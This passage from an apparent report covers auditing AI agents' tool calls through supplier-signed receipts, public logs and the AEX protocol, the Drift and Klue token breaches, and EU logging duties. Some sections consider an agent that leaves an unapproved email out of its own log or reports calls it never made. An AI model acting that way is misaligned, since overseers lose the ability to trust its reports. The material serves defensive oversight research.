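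The encryption hides the contents of a receipt but not which service signed it or the hash of the token. Anyone who has the token can compute that hash and find all the receipts for it. If an agent used the same token for every service, the mail service could see which other services the agent had called. MCP's rule that each token must name a single server would prevent this, but the firm would then have to search for each token separately.

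### Why revocation uses the log's clock

Suppose a thief steals the mail service's signing key on 3 March and the service revokes it on 5 March. On 10 March, the thief forges a receipt and dates it 1 March. Anyone who relied on that date would accept the receipt, because the key was still valid on 1 March.

Sello ignores that date and uses the time at which the log added the entry. It rejects a receipt if

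t(log) ≥ t(revoked)

The forgery entered the log on 10 March, so the firm rejects it. Real receipts that entered the log before 5 March remain valid, so the service can replace a key without invalidating its old receipts.

The rule would accept a forgery that the thief logged on 4 March. Firms may also keep a copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, so some might not know about the revocation until 6 March. The rule can also reject a genuine receipt if the mail service signed it just before the revocation but it entered the log afterwards.

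### What Sello costs

Receipts take little storage or computing time. A complete signed receipt is 467 bytes, however large the invoice is, because it contains hashes instead of the files. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, making one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. A service that handled 1,000 calls a second would need a little less than half of one processor core to make the receipts. An overseer could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

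These figures exclude network time. Figuera used a simulated log inside the same program, so the tests didn't measure how long a public log would take to accept an entry. The mail service can avoid delaying its reply to the agent by submitting the receipt afterwards. But the firm would then have a reply before it had a receipt, and if the service crashed in between, it might never log the receipt.

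### Which failures each signer can expose

| Who signs | Accidental failure | Dishonest supplier | Changes between agent and supplier | False report by the agent or its platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime (NabaOS) | If the tool reports an error | No | No | By the model, but not by the platform |
| Proxy (Agent Receipts, Farley, Microsoft) | If the tool reports an error | No | No | By the agent, and by the platform if the overseer runs the proxy |
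| Both ends (Signet) | If the tool reports an error | No, but the signature proves who made the false statement | Yes, before the supplier acts | Invented replies, but the platform can hide receipts |
| Receiving service (Sello) | If the service notices it | No, but the signature proves who made the false statement | Yes, afterwards, if the overseer has its own copy of the call | Invented and hidden calls, if the service logs every call |

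No signer can reliably expose a dishonest supplier. If the mail service keeps a copy of the invoice to sell, it can sign an accurate receipt for the email without mentioning the copy. It can also sign a false receipt for an email it never sent. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, but an accounting service's receipt for creating invoice 1047, for example, couldn't confirm that the mail service delivered it.

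If the supplier signs a false receipt, the firm can at least use it as evidence against the supplier later. That could deter a supplier that expects customers to check, but it does little about hidden copies, because the customer sees no sign of them.

Figuera also compares Sello with seven other systems on four properties: signing by the receiving service, encryption to the overseer's key, publication in a public log and retrieval by the overseer. Sello has all four, and none of the others has more than one in full. But Figuera chose these properties as Sello's design goals and did the scoring, so Sello's perfect score isn't surprising. At least one entry is doubtful, because Signet gets a "no" for signing by the receiving service, although Figuera says elsewhere in the paper that Signet's tool server signs with its own key. Another is out of date, because Farley's August draft describes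 an optional way to put receipts in a public log.

### Receipts that never appear

If the mail service issues receipts for three emails, the firm can verify all three without knowing whether there was a fourth. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing solves this. Suppose an agent keeps its own signed log, and consider two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sent three approved emails and logged them. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out. Write R for the records that an auditor receives:

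R(three emails) = R(three emails and a hidden one)

Any rule that uses only R must give the same result for both histories. "Every email had approval" would be wrong for the second history, and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong for the first. The only sound conclusion is that the records are not enough to determine whether every email had approval.

Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who removed entries from agents' logs or added false ones. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside that software detected all of them.

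A second record therefore helps if someone else keeps it and every relevant action has to pass through the system that records it. In an example that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and the company's mail gateway log lists four. The extra entry doesn't prove that the agent hid an email, because a person might have used the same account, but it gives the auditor a specific email to investigate. The design firm could make its agent send all email through such a gateway, then check the agent's log for missing emails.

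The firm has no gateway inside the mail service, so it can't check what the service sent. In Zhao's model, the agent and its operator are under suspicion, but the argument applies equally to a supplier. The mail service may have sent only the invoice, or it may also have sent a hidden copy without issuing a receipt for it. The firm has the same records in both cases.

The hash of the output can't reveal a hidden copy either, because the copy doesn't change the output. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean program and one with a forbidden side effect are equally likely and return the same output, a judge who sees only the request and the output can't guess which program ran with better than 50% accuracy.

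### When the log leaves receipts out

Another problem with Sello is that the log may not return every receipt it holds. If the firm has 20 receipts and the operator returns ten, all ten inclusion proofs are valid, but they don't show that the other ten exist.

This can happen without bad intentions. Sello's first version uses Rekor, a public log for software signatures, which doesn't index arbitrary labels such as Sello's token hash. Without extra software, the firm may not be able to search for its receipts. It could also search the wrong log. Figuera proposes three remedies, but Sello's first version includes none of them.

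The log's operator signs a statement that the ten receipts are all the matching entries up to a certain point in the log. The operator can still lie, but if another matching receipt from before that point turns up later, the firm can prove that the statement was false.

*Reading the whole log.* If the firm downloads every entry and searches for its own, the operator can't leave out individual results. This gives the strongest assurance of the three, but a log with a billion receipts would take up about 467 gigabytes, not counting the proofs. A small firm would have to pay another company to search it, and then trust that company's answer.

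The mail service submits each receipt to several independent logs and the firm searches all of them, so a receipt disappears only if every log leaves it out. This is probably the most practical remedy for a small firm, as long as the mail service does use all the logs.

All three remedies can find only receipts that a service has logged. If the mail service makes a hidden copy and issues no receipt for it, the firm could read every log without finding it. The logs also won't show what the agent does without calling a service that uses Sello. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limitation, because an empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted elsewhere.

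Figuera sketches a partial answer in which some services would send regular signed messages whether or not the agent called them. If the messages stopped, the firm would know that something was blocking them. Regular messages could show that the channel was working, but not that the agent had made no calls to services outside it.

A firm that runs its own client can compare its record of calls with the receipts. If a call has no receipt, it means that the agent invented the call, the service failed to log it, or the log left it out. A receipt with no matching call may mean that someone stole the token or that the agent acted outside its normal path. The comparison reveals missing receipts but not hidden copies.

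*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log is a valuable target because it can contain the whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning and personal data. Storing hashes instead reduces this risk, but investigators then need to get the original data from someone else.

### Why would a supplier sign?

When Figuera published Sello in May 2026, no service had adopted it. Figuera says services had no reason to, because there was no law, commercial pressure or demand from users. The obstacle is the risk to the service rather than the half a millisecond of computing. A signed receipt gives a customer evidence to use against the service, and a public log would let competitors count how many receipts the service issues.

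Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts as part of existing duties to keep logs, payment systems could refuse to pay services that don't issue them, or customers could pay more for services that do. Higher prices seem the least likely to work soon, because customers would first have to understand what a receipt proves. A large company could demand receipts in its contract with a mail service, but the design firm doesn't have the bargaining power to do that.

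The supplier would have more reason to take part if it got evidence too. With Signet, the mail service can prove what the agent asked for, which would help it in a dispute over a wrong address or account number. Sello doesn't give the mail service a signed request from the agent. A design where both sides sign may therefore appeal more to suppliers, even though Sello does more to keep receipts out of the control of the agent's platform.

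Suppliers can already sign receipts for some payments with little effort. x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services, has an optional extension for receipts. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, the server signs its price and terms before payment and signs a receipt when it returns a successful response. Sellers don't have to change the rest of their code. The documentation presents the receipts as a way to win customers' confidence, for example by letting buyers show that they paid for a service they are reviewing.

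However, these receipts contain too little for an overseer. They record the service's web address, the payer, the payment network, the time and, optionally, the payment's transaction number, but no hash of the input or output. In x402, receipts are supposed to "prove delivery", but the server issues one as soon as it returns a successful response. If the mail service used x402, the firm could prove that it had paid and received a response, but not which invoice the service had accepted or where the invoice had been sent.

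## The Salesloft Drift breach and oversight along a chain of suppliers

If the mail service produces a receipt that matches no call in the design firm's log, somebody may have stolen the firm's access token. In August 2025, a thief stole tokens from the supplier of an AI chat product and used them to copy many companies' data from a different supplier.

The product was Drift, a website chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. An administrator approves the connection once. Drift then receives an access token under OAuth, the framework that MCP also uses, and a refresh token for getting new access tokens, so nobody at the customer has to log in again. But a thief with copies of these tokens can get the same access.

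### How the thefts happened

The attacker was inside Salesloft's systems for months before using any customer's token. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025, according to the security notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* page. Between March and June, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account to download source code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens.

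*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported Salesforce records in bulk and searched them for passwords and keys to other services. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

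Larsen, a Google analyst, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that over 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesforce said that a "small number of customers" were affected. Google's figure is an estimate of how many organisations might have lost data, but it is more believable than Salesforce's description because at least one victim's investigation also found that the attack had hit hundreds of companies. According to another Google analyst, a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

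Drift's AI seems to have played no part in the breach. The attacker took the tokens and sent queries straight to Salesforce, which would also have worked with a supplier that had no AI product. But an agent that works across many services needs many such tokens, and the company that runs it often holds them.

### What one victim could reconstruct

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent the next two days counting records, studying how the support team worked and checking how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August, the attacker returned from a new internet address and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker deleted the export job 24 seconds later,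 which hid the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other log entries.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft said in a notice that it had detected a security issue that day, but did not say what had alerted it. As the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own data until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August.

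Cloudflare's customers were one step further down the supply chain. Some had pasted passwords or keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced the tokens and found no sign of misuse. On 2 September, sixteen days after the theft, it notified all affected customers that their passwords might have been stolen. Cloudflare itself had learned of the theft after six days.

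### Who could see the theft and who could stop it

| Party | What it could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | Activity in its own GitHub and Amazon accounts, but not queries sent straight to Salesforce | All OAuth connections to Drift, but not connections that used a customer's API key |
| Salesforce | Logins and queries made with Drift's tokens | Drift's access to every Salesforce account |
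| Cloudflare | Log entries for its own Salesforce account | Drift's access to that account |
| Cloudflare's customers | Nothing until Cloudflare told them | Use of any passwords they had shared, by changing them |

Salesforce had the best evidence of the queries because they ran on its systems. Larsen and colleagues found that deleting the jobs had not affected the logs, but they advised victims to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries. Cloudflare warns that logs of traffic between two suppliers can be difficult to capture. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) adds that attackers in such campaigns can export data in bulk without triggering the usual sign-in warnings.

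A fairly simple rule that Drift's token worked only from Drift's internet addresses would have blocked the attacker's logins, which came from rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. An attacker already inside Drift's systems might still have been able to send the queries from there. After the breach, Salesloft published the addresses that Drift's real traffic came from and told customers to treat any other address using a Drift token as suspicious.

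Customers could also cut off Drift themselves. Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens when it learned of the breach on 23 August. But it was hard to know which connections to cut. Salesloft at first said that customers who hadn't linked Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Only the customer could revoke API keys, at the service that had issued them.

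### Klue, ten months later

A very similar breach hit Klue, a market intelligence company, in June 2026. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June to add code to the service that connects Klue to other companies' products. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce told Klue about suspicious activity the next day, and Klue replaced the tokens that morning.

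The attacker therefore had about a day, compared with at least ten days in the Drift case. But Cloudflare's data had taken only three minutes to copy. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) reports that the attacker was already querying customers' accounts by the time Klue alerted those customers on 13 June. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including several security companies.

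Accounts differ on how the Klue attacker got in. Huntress, one of the victims, traced the attack to an old API credential made for an abandoned prototype, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. Klue names the GitHub token, but its investigators couldn't establish how the attacker had obtained it. Similarly, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account, according to a later CyberScoop article. A customer can't settle such questions without access to the supplier's systems.

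Trend Micro describes another breach, disclosed in April 2026, in which attackers used Google Workspace tokens from Context.ai, an AI company, to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a web hosting company.

### What an overseer loses at each handover

Suppose the design firm's agent runs on a rented platform, which uses an intermediary to reach the mail service. The Drift breach shows what the firm could lose through this chain of suppliers.

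It is easy to lose track of who is acting. A token shows which connection a request belongs to, so Salesforce could see that these requests used Drift's, but it couldn't tell from the token that a thief was sending them. In the firm's case, the mail service might see only the intermediary's account, so it couldn't tell which agent, or even which customer, had asked for the email.

The firm's limits on what its agent may do can also fail to reach the other suppliers in the chain. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors get in touch, but the token allowed an export of all Cloudflare's support cases, which is probably more access than a chatbot needs. If the firm tells its agent to email only existing customers, the mail service can't enforce this unless the permission it receives includes the rule.

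Sub-suppliers are even harder to track. Workday had to find out which of its vendors used Drift, and FINRA later told brokerage firms to find out which of theirs used Klue. A Cloudflare customer who put a password in a support request may never have heard of Drift. The chain can also grow after a customer signs up. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new companies that would process data for its services, which include Drift.

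The firm can revoke the token it gave its platform, but not tokens that the platform or intermediary obtained for the next company. MCP forbids passing on tokens, so each connection normally has its own. Revoking a token also doesn't bring back data that someone has already copied.

Finally, the firm may never learn the full effect of the breach. In its investigations under way in late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials again. The finding was encouraging, but it couldn't show where the copied data had gone or who might use it later.

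Oversight weakened unevenly along the chain. Salesforce, where the queries ran, had better evidence of them than Salesloft, whose tokens the thief used. Postmark's delivery records were also better evidence than anything on the victims' own machines. With more suppliers in between, an overseer is less likely to know that such a record exists, be able to get it, or receive it in time.

### When another supplier helps and when it hurts

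Whether a longer chain makes verification less reliable depends on what the firm needs the records for. If it wants to find out where somebody changed the account number on invoice 1047, it may need a usable record from every handover. Suppose there are five handovers, and each has a 95% chance of leaving such a record, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so the firm would be missing at least one record in nearly a quarter of cases. With fourteen handovers, it would have the full set less than half the time. The 95% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how quickly small gaps add up when every record matters.

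Extra suppliers can help if the firm wants to confirm a single fact, such as whether the mail service accepted the invoice at 14:02. Suppose several parties observed this directly, and each has a 5% chance of supporting a false account. If the firm checks all of them and rejects the account when even one disagrees, the chance that a false account gets through with k witnesses is

0.05ᵏ

This is 5% with one witness, 0.25% with two and 0.0125% (one in 8,000) with three. But a company that only copies the mail service's log doesn't count as another witness. The parties must also be independent, so that one company's lie or security breach doesn't affect the others.

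Shared suppliers break this independence. Suppose all three witnesses keep their signing keys with the same cloud company, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker there can make all of them support the same false account. The chance of a successful deception is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0101

or about one in 99 instead of one in 8,000. Adding more witnesses with the same cloud company would never bring it below 1%.

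If sharing means that all five records survive or disappear together, the chance of having the full set rises from 77% to 95%, but the chance of losing all five rises from about one in three million to one in twenty. An investigator who could have worked with three or four records might then have none. Drift had this kind of shared weakness, because hundreds of companies with separate Salesforce accounts all depended on tokens in one place.

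*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) makes the same point about agents, that if too many tasks go to the same few agents or services, their failures become correlated and can spread. An overseer that counts companies without checking which systems they share will overestimate how much of its evidence is independent.

### AEX: signed receipts for permitted changes

A chain of suppliers also makes it hard to tell a harmful change from a useful one. An agent's request to a model may pass through a gateway that adds default settings, and the reply may pass through a filter that removes card numbers. If the provider signs only its original reply, every permitted change to that reply will break the signature. If the client ignores broken signatures, it will also accept changes made by a malicious router.

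Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way for intermediaries to sign the changes they make. AEX adds an extra field to the messages of existing model APIs and leaves the rest of their format alone. With the gateway and filter above, it would work like this:

1. The firm's client sends its request with a nonce and says which fields the evidence must cover. It can recompute the hash of these fields and the nonce, r₀, at any time.
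2. The gateway adds its settings, giving a request with a new hash, r₁. It signs a receipt stating that it changed r₀ to r₁.
3. The model provider signs a statement linking the request to its reply, whose hash is o₀.
4. The filter removes the card numbers, giving a reply with hash o₁. It signs a receipt for the change from o₀ to o₁.
5. The company that returns the final reply checks the receipts and attaches them in one signed object.
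6. The client recomputes r₀ from the request it sent and o₁ from the reply it received. It checks every signature and makes sure that each receipt starts where the previous one ended:

r₀ → r₁ → model's reply → o₀ → o₁

If a router without a trusted key changes the account number in the reply, the hash won't match o₁ and the client will report tampering. The client can also mark the evidence as required, in which case a service that can't supply it should return an error instead of an unsigned reply.

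The client can choose to protect only certain fields, which lets gateways add harmless details such as tracking numbers. AEX also records when a protected field was absent, so if the firm protects the field that lists available tools and sends a request without that field, an intermediary can't add a tool list unnoticed.

Many models send replies in small pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a hash chain. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the pieces, and r and e are the hashes of the original request and the request after permitted changes, the calculation, leaving out some fixed labels, is

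h₀ = H(r ‖ e), and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ Cᵢ))

The starting value, h₀, ties the reply to this request. If the provider's stream arrives unchanged, the client can use signatures sent along the way to check the part received so far. If an intermediary rewrites the stream, the client has to wait for the final signature before it can safely act on any of the reply.

### What the prototype showed

Guan built a prototype with a gateway, two intermediaries and a simulated model provider, all on one computer. It passed all 60 automated tests, some of which used altered or incomplete replies. In 100 timed runs of five kinds of successful exchange, every reply passed the check. The gateway's median time to verify a reply ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds across the five kinds.

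These tests show that the protocol can work and that the checking adds little overhead, but not how it would perform over the internet or whether software from different companies would produce matching hashes. Guan defines the protocol only for an interface to language models, so MCP tool servers would need their own version.

The most serious weakness is that the client has to decide whom to trust. If the firm lets a router rewrite replies, the router can change the account number and sign a valid receipt for the change. The receipt names the router and can include a short label for the kind of change, but the client may never see the original reply. Guan says that AEX does not prove a permitted change was correct or reasonable. After the money has gone to the wrong account, AEX can help the firm find out who made the change.

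The receipts can also reveal which intermediaries took part. Guan treats this as a privacy risk, but it would give an overseer part of the list of sub-suppliers that Drift's customers lacked. Companies that did not sign a receipt would be missing.

AEX would not have prevented the Drift thefts. The thief sent new queries with valid tokens and did not need to alter anyone else's messages. Even if Salesforce had used a similar protocol, its signatures would only have confirmed that the replies came from those queries.

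### Giving each supplier less authority

Preventing this kind of theft requires tighter limits on the permission itself. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a signed credential in which a human owner gives a named agent certain permissions between set start and end times. The owner can revoke the credential early if the agent misbehaves.

If a service also made the caller prove that it was the named agent, a thief couldn't use a copied credential without the agent's private key. This would be safer than a token that works for anyone who has it. But the attacker in the Drift case was already in the system that held the tokens, and could probably have taken the agents' keys too if they had been stored there.

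The limits would also have to survive each handover. Write P₀ for the permissions that the firm gives its agent platform, P₁ for those the platform passes to an intermediary, and P₂ for those that reach the mail service. A safe rule would be

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

so that a supplier can pass on part of its authority but never add to it. The firm might allow its platform to email existing customers until Friday, and the platform might pass on permission to send one invoice to one address today. If the mail service checked the whole chain, a thief who stole that last permission could do very little with it.

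*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) focuses on how much authority to transfer while a task is running. It proposes a learnable policy and a formal way to divide responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain. To divide responsibility this way after a real incident, an investigator would still need reliable records of what each agent did.

The broader Google DeepMind framework by Tomašev and colleagues treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility as well as work, and recommends agreeing on monitoring before the work starts. It also calls for tighter control over actions that are hard to undo, so an agent would face stricter limits on sending an email than on drafting one. The paper doesn't test these principles in a working system.

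Tomašev and colleagues are concerned that agents may carry out any instruction that doesn't break an obvious rule. If agent A passes a slightly wrong request to B, and B passes it to C, perhaps nobody will question it. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. This could catch an invoice with an unfamiliar account number, as long as agents didn't ask too often.

The framework also allows short, routine and low-risk tasks to skip most of these steps, because the checks could take more effort than the task is worth. Emailing an invoice might qualify, even though the sender can't reliably recall it. Many of the tool calls an overseer most wants to verify are individually too small to justify much negotiation or monitoring.

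For larger tasks, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a system delegates a task only if it can check the result precisely, and otherwise divides the task into smaller parts until it can. The design firm could separate preparing the invoice, which it can check itself, from delivering it, which the customer can confirm. But however the firm divided the task, it would not be able to check that the mail service keeps no copy of the invoice.

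## What European law requires suppliers to record and disclose

If the design firm can't check whether the mail service kept a copy of its invoice, it can still rely on a law or contract that requires the service to keep records and show them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules on keeping and showing records, but they cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they do not apply yet.

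A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Those purposes include selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not sending invoices. Suppose the firm's agent also assesses which private customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, and writes the terms into each invoice. The agent would then be part of a high-risk system, and invoice 1047 would be one of that system's outputs.

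### Postponed to December 2027

The rules for such a system were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before then, lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The postponement covers every duty on logs and supplier agreements described below.

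Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. No harmonised standard yet specifies how detailed a company's logs should be.

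If a system is on the market before the new date, the rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. This exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A company that launched the firm's agent in November 2027 could therefore sell it in 2029 without meeting the logging rules, as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Few agents are likely to stay unchanged for years, but the amendments don't settle whether connecting a new tool server, or running new code on an old one, counts as a change to the agent's design.

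Since August 2025, European law has required companies that make general-purpose AI models to document the models' abilities and limits for companies that build systems on them. This documentation wouldn't help anyone find out what an agent did on a particular task.

### What the agent's logs have to contain

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. In the example, a software company sold the agent to the design firm, so the software company is the provider and the design firm, our overseer, is the deployer.

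The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online edition of the Act, gives the basic rule on logs. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it
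- helping the deployer to monitor it in use

The article lists what a log must contain, such as the time of each use and the data that produced a match, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The software company has to decide which events are relevant for the firm's agent. A record of every tool call with its input and reply would very likely be enough, but a line that reads "invoice sent" might be enough too.

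Article 12 also has no rule about hashes, signatures or who stores the log. Signed receipts would meet the duty, but an ordinary file that the company could edit probably would too. The logs are meant to help honest companies notice problems, and an outsider who doubts a company's honesty would need stronger evidence.

### Logs "under their control"

The software company and the design firm must each keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Each duty applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control". *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, sets out the software company's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the design firm's.

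If the agent runs on the firm's computers, the firm has to keep the record of the call to `send_email` and of the reply. If the software company runs the agent on its own servers, the software company has most of this duty. Neither has to keep the mail service's list of recipients, because neither controls it, and the list is arguably not a log generated by the AI system. The mail service is neither the provider nor the deployer, so these two articles don't require it to keep anything.

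The qualification is fair, since nobody should be fined for losing a record they never had, but it means the duty covers fewer logs as more of the work moves to suppliers. A firm that runs its tools locally will have more logs to keep than one that uses remote tools for the same job, and neither article requires firms to choose the arrangement that leaves them with better records.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, expects practical problems with obtaining and keeping logs. When a system depends on an outside API, its provider typically can't see the logs kept at the other end, and with cloud services it may have only partial access or none. Logs that are accessible may still be deleted too soon. OpenAI keeps its logs of data sent to outside tool servers for 30 days, so anyone who needs them for six months has to save a copy before they are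 deleted.

Article 26 also requires the firm to monitor the agent. If the firm has reason to think that the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the software company and the authorities and stop using the agent. It must report serious incidents immediately. These duties depend on the firm noticing a problem, and it would not notice a hidden copy of an invoice.

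### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the part of the Act that could apply to the mail service's records. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated" in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

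The Act doesn't list what the agreement should contain. The AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing parts of the Act, may publish model terms, but it doesn't have to, and companies don't have to use them. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could disclose whether they keep logs of their part in the system's work, and share relevant logs when the provider suspects a risk. Suppliers could also promise to announce changes without being asked, which would help most with remote tool servers, whose code can change unnoticed.

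The duty has an exception for tools, services, processes and components, other than general-purpose AI models, that a third party offers to the public under a free and open-source licence. Most tool servers that people download from npm would qualify, so the publisher of a package like postmark-mcp would owe the software company no information. The exception makes sense for volunteers who give their code away, but it means the software company has to check the code itself. A supplier that runs open-source code as a remote service probably can't rely on the exception, because the licence covers the code and not the service the customer is using.

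The 2026 amendments made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by the Act's middle band of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new wording refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers, importers and distributors but not suppliers of ordinary tools, so it is doubtful whether a mail service that refused to sign an agreement could be fined, though the software company could be.

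The design firm isn't a party to any of these agreements. If the mail service agrees to share its logs, it shares them with the software company, and the firm gets them only if its own contract provides for that.

If the firm instead bought a general-purpose agent and decided by itself to use it for credit checks, this change of purpose makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The company that sold the agent must then provide documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the seller owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn the agent into a high-risk system, so one sentence in the terms of use could leave a small firm to meet all the duties without the seller's help.

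### Does an outside tool server count as a supplier?

Agents often call services that their developers never dealt with. A firm might buy an agent and connect its own mail account to it months later, or the agent might find a public tool server while doing a task. It is unsettled whether Article 25(4) covers such services.

On the broad reading, the article covers a mail service, because the agent uses it and the article mentions no other condition. Being free to use doesn't exempt a service either, since Schnurr notes that free web services typically have no open-source licence. The software company would therefore need a written agreement with every service its agent may call.

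Schnurr prefers a narrow reading, in which a supplier has duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider for that particular high-risk system. The main argument is that when an agent connects to a service while running, the service may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and nobody has had a chance to sign a contract. Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which suggests a deliberate choice by the provider. Schnurr worries that a broader duty would extend rules meant for high-risk systems to ordinary digital services, and that suppliers might then refuse to serve high-risk customers, including those in medicine.

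The paper is part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Large suppliers would have fewer obligations under the narrow reading. Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions, and the practical problem exists regardless of who supported the work.

The wording of the Act fits the broad reading better. Open-source publishers seldom have a contract about a particular high-risk system, so under the narrow reading they would hardly need an exception. When lawmakers rewrote the paragraph in July 2026, a month after Schnurr's paper, they added AI models to the list but did not add a condition about direct contracts. The broad reading would work if software companies limited their agents to a closed list of services that had signed, like the list Enclawed uses for Gmail's tools. Agents that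 look for new tools as they work couldn't operate that way.

Under the narrow reading, the mail service in our example would probably have no duties under the article, because the article concerns agreements with the provider and the mail service's contract is with the design firm, which is the deployer. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they already had such a contract and their conduct showed that they knew of the use and accepted it.

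The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) announced that guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers would follow. Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the Act should be interpreted.

For invoice 1047, the duties from December 2027 would look like this:

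| Party | Records it has | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software company (provider) | The agent's logs, if it runs the agent | Keep them for at least six months; make agreements with suppliers |
| Design firm (deployer) | Logs on its own machines | Keep them for at least six months; monitor the agent |
| Model provider | The model's requests and replies, and calls to hosted tools | Agree with the software company on what to share |
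| Mail service | The actual recipients and the delivery status | The same on the broad reading; probably nothing on the narrow one |
| Publisher of an open-source tool server | Usually none | Nothing |
| The mail service's own subcontractors | Possibly a copy of the email | Nothing directly to the software company or the firm, on the narrow reading |

For subcontractors, Schnurr proposes that each company should get information from its own suppliers and pass it on. This avoids a separate contract between every pair of companies, but Article 25(4) largely does not cover what companies further up the chain owe one another. Passing information along the chain could also be slow. After the Drift breach, Cloudflare's customers learned of the theft ten days after Cloudflare did.

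### Banks can inspect their suppliers

Financial companies in the EU already have much stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA covers suppliers of digital services whether or not AI is involved, and the financial company remains fully responsible for what it outsources.

If a bank uses the mail service for notices that it considers part of a critical or important function, its contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the service. They may also copy relevant documents on site. If an audit would affect the rights of the service's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The contract must also state whether the service may subcontract the work and in which countries it will process the data. The bank must keep a register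 of all its technology contracts, so it should at least know whether it was a customer if a supplier like Drift is breached.

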